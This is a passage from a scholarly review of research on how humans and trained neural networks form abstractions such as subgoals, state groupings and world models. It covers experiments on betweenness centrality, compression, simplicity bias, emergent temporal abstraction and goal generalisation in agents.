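Earlier experiments had mostly used graphs with an obvious bottleneck, where the theories agree. Correa and colleagues compared the theories' predictions on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states. When they assumed iterative deepening, a search that tries all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on, the best subgoals closely matched the states with high betweenness centrality. When they assumed random wandering, the best subgoals matched the states with the most neighbours.

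The experiment used 30 of these graphs, chosen at random from 1,676 that suited its design. Of the 952 people who finished it, 806 navigated well enough to be included, between 21 and 30 for each graph. Each person made 30 longer trips between icons placed randomly around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph. Between these, they made one-step trips, which the program chose so that the most useful subgoals would not simply be the places people had visited most. Afterwards, people named a subgoal for each of ten trips, in answer to two differently worded questions, and chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to.

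The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers to the direct question about subgoals than random choice did. The numbers are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher values mean better predictions.

| What determines the subgoal | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 |
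| Shortest code for behaviour (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 |
| Inferred clusters (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 |
| How often the person had visited the place | 3,223 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 |
| Graph cuts | 1,504 |
| Planning cost, random wandering | 687 |

Betweenness did best overall. Among the theories that derive subgoals from a purpose or from inference, the one based on how much computation planning takes with iterative deepening did best. Both also led their categories on the other questions, and when Correa and colleagues used the theories to predict which of several equally short routes people had taken.

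The comparison is somewhat unfair to the theories based on groups because they predict regions, so someone has to decide which states at the edge of a region count as its subgoals. That is easy when a road joins two regions but ambiguous when the bottleneck is a single place. Many of the eight-state graphs also have no clear regions. The results are therefore good evidence about where people put subgoals but weaker evidence about whether people also group the places in between.

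### Cause and shortcut

Correa and colleagues suggest that people use betweenness as a shortcut for finding subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. On this view, people have such a rule because it makes planning easier, and the connections between places determine which ones it picks. Another reading is that people simply choose subgoals by betweenness, or something like it, and that easier planning is a side effect. The data don't distinguish between these readings because the two theories make such similar predictions.

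An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing how people search while keeping the graph the same. If subgoals serve to reduce the computation needed for planning, they should change with the search, whereas betweenness would stay the same. Correa and colleagues couldn't run this test because people do most of their planning in their heads, and the researchers don't know which search their participants used.

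Exact betweenness also takes too much computation to be a plausible shortcut. People could estimate it by remembering which places they pass through most often. The one-step trips tested this idea, and visit counts fit the answers much less well. People might still be counting only the places on their longer trips or on routes they imagine. A preference for places with high betweenness may also develop from practice at getting around, as *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports for neural networks.

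The weights in betweenness can also reflect how often people make each trip. Correa and colleagues gave all pairs of places equal weight and chose the longer trips at random, so their results don't conflict with the ring experiments. They also told people that setting subgoals might help, so their evidence is about which subgoals people choose, not whether they would set any without the hint.

### Which features to ignore

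People also group situations that have no location. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), 33 people learned which of two fruits various cartoon characters preferred. The characters differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe angle. In each block of trials, only two of these features determined the preference. People knew that one feature didn't matter but had to discover which.

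A learner that tracks all three features has eight states, while one that ignores the irrelevant feature has four. Cortese and colleagues fitted both kinds of learner to each of 449 blocks. The four-state learner fitted better in 47 per cent of them, mainly those in which people learned fast. Most people behaved like the eight-state learner at the start of the session and like the four-state learner by the end.

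Simplicity can explain why people would drop a feature, but not which one they dropped. Ignoring any one of the three features leaves four states, but only one of the resulting representations predicts the reward. Brain scans linked the choice of feature to value. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose with the expected reward. When the expected reward was high, this activity was also more closely coupled to activity in the visual cortex, and people who showed a larger increase in coupling learned faster.

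Correlations like these don't establish a cause, so 22 of the participants returned for a second experiment. In the scanner, they earned money for making a disc grow on a screen. They didn't know that its size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one feature, such as a particular colour. They then did 16 more blocks of the fruit task. The four-state learner was the better fit in 123 of 176 blocks where the rewarded feature was relevant, compared with 90 of 176, about chance, where it was irrelevant.

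Rewarding brain activity associated with a feature thus changed how people represented a later task. The reward may have worked by drawing their attention to the feature, which is close to the mechanism Cortese and colleagues propose.

Rats in a somewhat similar task mostly kept the larger representation. Song, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, studied 22 rats that smelled one of three odours and then chose between two wells. One odour signalled a reward only at the left well, another only at the right, and the third at either. In each stretch of trials, one well gave a better reward than the other, whatever the odour, so a rat could have used the forced-choice trials to learn which well to pick when it was free to choose. Learning this way requires four states, two of which the odours share.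 A model with six states, one for each combination of odour and well, fitted the choices of 21 of the 22 rats better.

In simulations, the four-state representation sped up learning after each change but increased total reward by only about 5 per cent, which may not be enough reason for a learner to compress six states into four. The four-state version may also not be simpler in every respect. Song and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to form because it depends on how odour and well combine, while the six-state version treats them as separate features.

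### Goals and movements, together or apart

A musician can play a familiar song on a new instrument because the melody doesn't depend on the finger movements. Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, tested whether people store goals and movements separately in this way. Participants used keys to move a circle around a six-by-six grid and find which of several labelled squares gave a reward. The circle's colour indicated the context, which determined both which square was rewarded and what each key did.

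In the first of three experiments, with 129 people, each set of keys always went with the same goal. New contexts then either kept or swapped these pairings. People found the right goal more often when the pairings stayed the same, so they had learned keys and goals as a unit. In the second experiment, with 114 people, keys and goals were only loosely related. On their first attempt in a new context, people chose the overall most common goal 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, whichever keys they had. They seemed to treat goals separately from keys. The third experiment, with 115 people and a relationship of intermediate strength, produced both effects.

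Knowing the keys removed all the uncertainty about the goal in the first experiment, 16 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. Franklin and Frank conclude that people learn from past tasks which parts of their knowledge belong together. People generalised even in the last two experiments, where a simulated learner that started from scratch in each context would have earned more.

Memory could explain some of this. People had to learn three contexts in the first experiment, seven in the second and five in the third, so they had more to remember when the link between keys and goals was weaker. Franklin and Frank acknowledge that people might learn goals and keys together when they have the memory for it and separately when they don't. An experiment with the same number of contexts throughout would help separate the effect of memory from the effect of the link.

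Experience outside the laboratory also seems to matter. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) cites a large study of virtual navigation in which people were better at navigating mazes that had the same general structure as the place where they grew up.

### Compressing tasks yet to come

A person who names a useful pattern after one task benefits from the name only if the pattern occurs again. Most compression methods choose which patterns to name by how much the names would have shortened past solutions. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) propose in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* that people instead name the patterns they expect to shorten future solutions.

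In their experiments, people reproduced black and white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid by combining simple shapes with operations such as adding, reflecting and inverting. They could save any intermediate result as a "helper" and use it in later trials. The usefulness of a set of helpers *H* for a set of solutions *P* is

$$\mathrm{CU}(H, P) = \sum_{h \in H} |h| \cdot \mathrm{occ}(h, P)$$

where |*h*| is the size of the helper and occ(*h*, *P*) is the number of solutions that contain it, with overlaps counted only once. Suppose someone has just finished a pattern of size 8 that includes a part of size 5. Judged by that one solution, the whole pattern is the better helper, with a score of 8 against 5. If the next three patterns reuse only the part, its score rises to 20, while the whole pattern stays at 8.

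Thirty people saw 14 patterns, each new one extending an earlier one, so saving what had worked before was a good strategy. Another 30 saw 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden part, and the program for each pattern added this part to another shape, subtracted the other shape from it, overlapped the two, or inverted the part first. No pattern in a group made the others shorter to build, so the shared part was the best helper. People completed 92 per cent of the patterns in the first sequence and 82 per cent in the second.

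Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared the helpers people chose with the ones six models chose. Some of the models compressed past solutions, and two used the language model GPT-5.2 to represent a general preference for natural-looking shapes. People's choices reflected the hidden rule behind each sequence in a way that neither kind of model reproduced.

The paper does not establish how people predict the coming tasks, so it provides stronger evidence against the alternatives than for any particular process. If the proposal is right, people still prefer short descriptions, but what they shorten depends on the tasks they expect. Two people with the same past solutions and the same preference for short descriptions could then save different helpers because they expect different patterns in the coming tasks.

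## Which abstractions trained neural networks form unprompted

Researchers can choose everything a neural network trains on, which they can't do with a person's past experience, and they can look inside the network afterwards. If training rewards only correct predictions or reaching a goal, and the network still forms something like regions or subgoals, these must come from the data, the network's architecture or the way training adjusts its parameters.

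### Training on shortest paths

In *Learning to Decompose*, Yuxuan Li and James McClelland asked whether a network trained only to find shortest paths comes to favour the same states as people. They used the 30 eight-state graphs on which people's subgoals had matched betweenness centrality, and added 50 random graphs with 15 states. The network received a label for the graph, a start and a goal, and had to produce a shortest path between them. It received no list of the graph's connections and had to learn them from the paths.

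They trained two types of transformer on three-quarters of the start–goal pairs. An autoregressive transformer wrote the path one state at a time, while a masked transformer was given the path's length and filled in the blanks. On unseen pairs with at least two states between start and goal, the autoregressive transformer got the whole path right 80 per cent of the time and the masked one 98 per cent.

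Pairs of states joined by several equally short paths show whether a network prefers one path over the others. In the two-by-three grid shown earlier, three shortest paths lead from state 1 to state 6: 1–3–4–6, 1–3–5–6 and 1–2–4–6. The middle states, 3 and 4, each have a betweenness of 3.33, and the corners each have 0.83, so the path through both middle states has the highest average betweenness. A network with no preference would choose that path a third of the time. During training, the program picked among equally short paths at random, so the examples didn't favour any of them.

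Both types of transformer chose the path with the highest average betweenness more often than chance. Betweenness also predicted their choices better than the number of neighbours did. The effects were small, partly because the two measures often favour the same path, but consistent across four training runs.

The networks' preference for high-betweenness states rose sharply early in training, then declined but stayed above chance. These states appear in the solutions to many problems, so a network can learn to favour them before it has learned the individual routes. This preference helped early on with problems whose solutions contained such a state, but the networks also put these states on paths where they didn't belong. They learned more of these exceptions as training went on.

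The networks may simply have favoured states they had seen more often. To check, Li and McClelland added filler problems, mostly single moves, to balance how often each state appeared. The autoregressive transformer still developed the same preference. They suggest that the network learns little from single moves, because the input already contains both ends of the move. If so, the control doesn't balance how much the network learns from each appearance of a state.

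A more informative comparison used the same graphs with different tasks. Networks trained on random walks from start to goal learned to produce valid walks. Some of these were shortest paths, but these shortest paths didn't favour high-betweenness states. Other networks learned to visit every state exactly once on the three-community graph from Schapiro and co-authors' experiment. Their mistakes showed no bias towards high-betweenness states either.

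The connections alone therefore don't produce the preference, although they determine which paths are shortest. In the two-by-three grid, a middle state lies inside a shortest path four times as often as a corner does, but a long random walk visits a middle state only 1.5 times as often as a corner. The task determines which of these patterns the network is trained on.

Architecture seems to matter less, since recurrent networks developed the same preference, as did autoregressive transformers given a list of the graph's connections instead of its label. These transformers solved over 60 per cent of the longer problems on graphs they had never seen, so the preference doesn't depend on memorising particular states.

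Whether the networks had subgoals is less clear. The masked transformer could fill in the blanks in any order, but tended to fill in high-betweenness states midway through, not first. The networks also learned from correct answers, while people had to explore, and the networks needed far more practice. Li and McClelland suggest that unequal tasks or rewards would shift the preference by changing which routes are worth learning. That would fit the ring experiments, but they did not train networks on such tasks.

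### Why simple functions are common

The early surge looks like what happens when a learner finds a simple rule before the exceptions. Li and McClelland did not test that explanation, but neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training.

A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its input *x* is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if *wx* + *b* is positive and 0 otherwise. If *w* and *b* are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit always outputs 0 with probability 3/8 and always outputs 1 with probability 3/8. It copies its input with probability only 1/8 and reverses it with probability only 1/8, because fewer settings of *w* and *b* produce these functions.

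*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives a reason to expect a similar bias in large networks. Randomly chosen parameters tend to produce simple functions under certain conditions, one of which is that the procedure for turning parameters into a function is short even when the function is complex. Neural networks meet this condition because the procedure is to put the parameters into the network and evaluate it on every input.

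Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias in networks with seven true-or-false inputs and one true-or-false output. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. For random parameters, the probability of getting a function *f* follows a bound of the form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants and *K*(*f*) measures how compactly a compression algorithm can store the function's 128 outputs. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2*ᴷ*. In an ordinary network the two effects nearly cancel, so random parameters produce functions across a wide range of complexity. A function drawn at random from all 2¹²⁸ would almost certainly be complex.

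To test whether the bias matters, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in some networks by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. They trained both kinds of network on half of the inputs until neither made any errors, then tested them on the other half. The networks with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was complex. Because the experiment changed the bias while keeping the target functions the same, it is evidence that the bias causes networks to make fewer mistakes on simple functions. The experiment only covers networks that learn from correct answers.

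The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) scored network architectures by how gradually their outputs change with their inputs before training. The paper's own architecture, also called SimBa, scored highest. It normalises the inputs and internal signals and lets information skip layers. On difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, adding only the skipping connections to a standard network raised the average return by 50 points, adding only the internal normalisation raised it by 150, and using all the components raised it by 550. In three humanoid tasks, the standard network did worse as it grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters, while SimBa kept improving.

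The components with higher simplicity scores were thus associated with better performance, but they also stabilise learning, so simplicity may not be the only reason. Lee and colleagues did not examine which states the networks treated alike. Their measure wouldn't necessarily favour grouping places by room. If an agent receives its coordinates as input, a bias towards gradual change would tend to give similar values to places on opposite sides of a thin wall.

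### A map that takes no less space than a list

If networks prefer simple functions, one might expect them to form a map of a domain only when the map saves space. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found otherwise. They trained networks to memorise the connections of a graph, by giving them a state and asking for a neighbour. A network can do this in two ways:

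- It can give every state an arbitrary code and store the connections in a lookup table.
- It can give every state coordinates, arranged so that the coordinates of two connected states match closely.

A network that stores coordinates also stores information about pairs of states that never appeared together in training, because states a few steps apart tend to have similar coordinates. Transformers and other networks formed such a geometry. In its simplest version, the coordinates correspond mainly to the leading eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which separate the two rooms. The networks learned these eigenvectors even though the training objective did not specify them.

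The geometry can also help with planning. In one task, many long branches of equal length lead out from a central state. The network learned every connection and the full paths to some of the branch ends, then had to produce the paths to other ends. With only a lookup table, it would have to trace a whole branch back from its end to choose the first step, and learning to do this without feedback on each step should take exponentially longer as the branches grow. The networks still succeeded on massive graphs. With coordinates, choosing the branch roughly amounts to finding which first step leads toward the target end.

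The networks formed a geometry even when it was no more compact than a lookup table, so saving space doesn't explain the result. A table needs about one entry per connection, while a geometry needs several coordinates per state. For the two-room domain, a table needs seven entries, while a geometry needs 12 numbers even with only two coordinates per state. The geometry also formed when nothing limited the network's size and when training included no path-finding. In a simplified two-layer network, Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the geometry to a bias towards leading eigenvectors that arises from the ordinary training loss, but the cause in transformers is still unknown.

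These networks provide good evidence that connectivity can shape a representation even when this doesn't reduce description length. The evidence doesn't rule out every kind of simplicity, since the leading eigenvectors are also the smoothest patterns on the graph. A map also doesn't imply a preference for particular subgoals, since Li and McClelland's networks trained on random walks had no such preference.

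### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

Methods such as option-critic, which learn skills and how to use them at the same time, often learn useless skills. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, instead looked for skills in networks that had learned only to predict. The networks learned from recordings of expert agents visiting coloured places in a set order, either on a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot controlled joint by joint. They predicted the expert's next action and, to some extent, its next observation. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

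In the grid, a simple linear classifier could read the expert's current subgoal from the network's internal activity, and it became more certain as the expert's actions gave more evidence. But information that a classifier can read may play no part in what the network does. To test this, the researchers changed the activity itself. For each subgoal *g*, they trained a matrix *U*₍*g*₎ that modifies the activity *e* halfway through the network:

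$$e \leftarrow e + U_{g}\,e$$

Applying one matrix made the network move toward the corresponding place over many steps. Applying several in turn let it solve tasks with longer sequences of subgoals in new orders, without retraining. The network's activity therefore contained something close to options, which the researchers could switch on individually.

In these tests the researchers supplied the subgoals. They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, on unlabeled recordings to find both the matrices and the moments to switch between them. Its objective adds the error in predicting actions to a penalty for the information the metacontroller sends, which is another rate-distortion trade-off. When they kept the first network's parameters fixed, the metacontroller switched almost exactly when the expert moved to a new subgoal.

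When the metacontroller and the action-predicting network trained together, this structure disappeared. For most settings of the penalty, the metacontroller switched once, at the start, and treated the rest of the recording as a single skill. Since the objective was the same in both cases, the pressure to compress can't by itself explain the useful subgoals. The metacontroller found them only when the other network had already learned a suitable representation by predicting actions.

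In new tasks with a reward only at the end, the first network had about a one in a million chance of success when it chose individual actions at random, and standard reinforcement learning failed. An agent that instead chose among the metacontroller's skills learned to succeed in most attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the tasks were controlled and built from sequences of subgoals. The experts' behaviour therefore already contained the abstraction. The experiment shows that a network can recover subgoals without labels, but not that it would form the same ones from a domain's connections or from behaviour that isn't organised into subgoals.

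### When reward fits several goals

Suppose an agent in a maze earns a reward for reaching a red cross. The reward fits the goals "go to red things" and "go to crosses" equally well, just as vegetation and rock colour were equally simple ways to sort fishing spots. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested which features an agent's behaviour comes to depend on. They trained 108 agents, some on one goal object and some on two in succession, in mazes that changed every time. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, which included colours and shapes that had never been goals.

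The choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted for each agent, one per object, correctly predicted its more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and among individual features the cross shape had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Earlier work had found a similar bias towards shape in this type of image-processing network.

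Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second one. If the two goals shared a feature, as a red cross and a black cross do, the agent came to value that feature more, and learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what the agent finally pursued.

These results suggest that the agents favoured shape over colour because of the network's own biases and the order in which it encountered its tasks. Neither the mazes' connections nor the number of features explains the preference. But Brown and Young measured only choices, so their results can't show how the agents represented the objects.

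### What a capable agent must have learned

Experiments with particular networks leave open whether a different design could avoid learning a domain's structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with a wide enough range of goals can't avoid it. They consider goals with up to *n* subgoals and an agent that achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe how this agent responds to different goals can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

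$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-T(s'\mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose the door in the two-room domain sticks, and attempts to go through it succeed 70 per cent of the time. The agent can achieve its goal either by starting with action A and then getting through on at most *k* of the next ten attempts, or by starting with action B and then getting through on more than *k*. An optimal agent starts with B when *k* is 6 or less and with A when *k* is 7 or more. Its first action therefore shows which outcome is likelier, and the value of *k* at which it switches shows that about seven in ten attempts succeed.

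With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound for this door is 0.07, and longer goals make it tighter. But if all goals concern only the result of the next action, an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random domain with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the average error was still low and fell as the agent mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose actions at random and to domains that the agent can observe only in part. For agents that randomise, the result requires a success rate more than half that of the best possible agent.

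These theorems imply that any generally competent agent must know the transitions between states, whatever its architecture. But they give no reason to group states, because the goals can refer to any individual state. An agent that merged states 1 and 2 would fail when asked to reach one of them in particular. An agent with narrower goals may be able to merge them. Richens and colleagues also note that the proof shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

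### Accurate predictions from shortcuts

A network can also store information about transitions as many local rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million sequences of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted later positions with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which follows from Newton's law of gravitation, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, velocities and positions.

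Newton's law would describe the forces in every sample with one short formula. The transformer did not extrapolate from that formula, despite its accurate predictions and any bias it had towards simple functions. A formula that is short in a physicist's notation may not be simple for a network, because what is simple for a network depends on its architecture and inputs.

To find out what the networks group together, Vafa and colleagues trained them further on small sets of examples with arbitrary labels. In one test, the original training data came from a walker on a line of five positions, and the new labels depended only on the walker's position. A network that generalises by position should give the same answer to any two sequences of moves that end in the same place, and should be able to give different answers to sequences that end in different places.

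A transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 when trained on the same data, so architecture affected the result. Both networks' top prediction for the next move was always legal, but this test is easy on the line because staying put is always allowed.

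When the networks made errors, they tended to treat two states alike if the same moves were legal in both. On the line, this puts the three inner positions in one group and each end in a group of its own. Model reduction could start from the same three groups, but it would then split the inner positions, because moving left reaches the end from position 2 but not from position 3.

The board game Othello gave similar results. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. After the transformer was pretrained to predict moves in 20 million games, its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 to 0.62, while its score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.70. The pretraining had apparently made it more likely to treat different boards as the same.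 The networks came to ignore differences that don't immediately affect which moves are legal, although they weren't designed to reduce the number of states.
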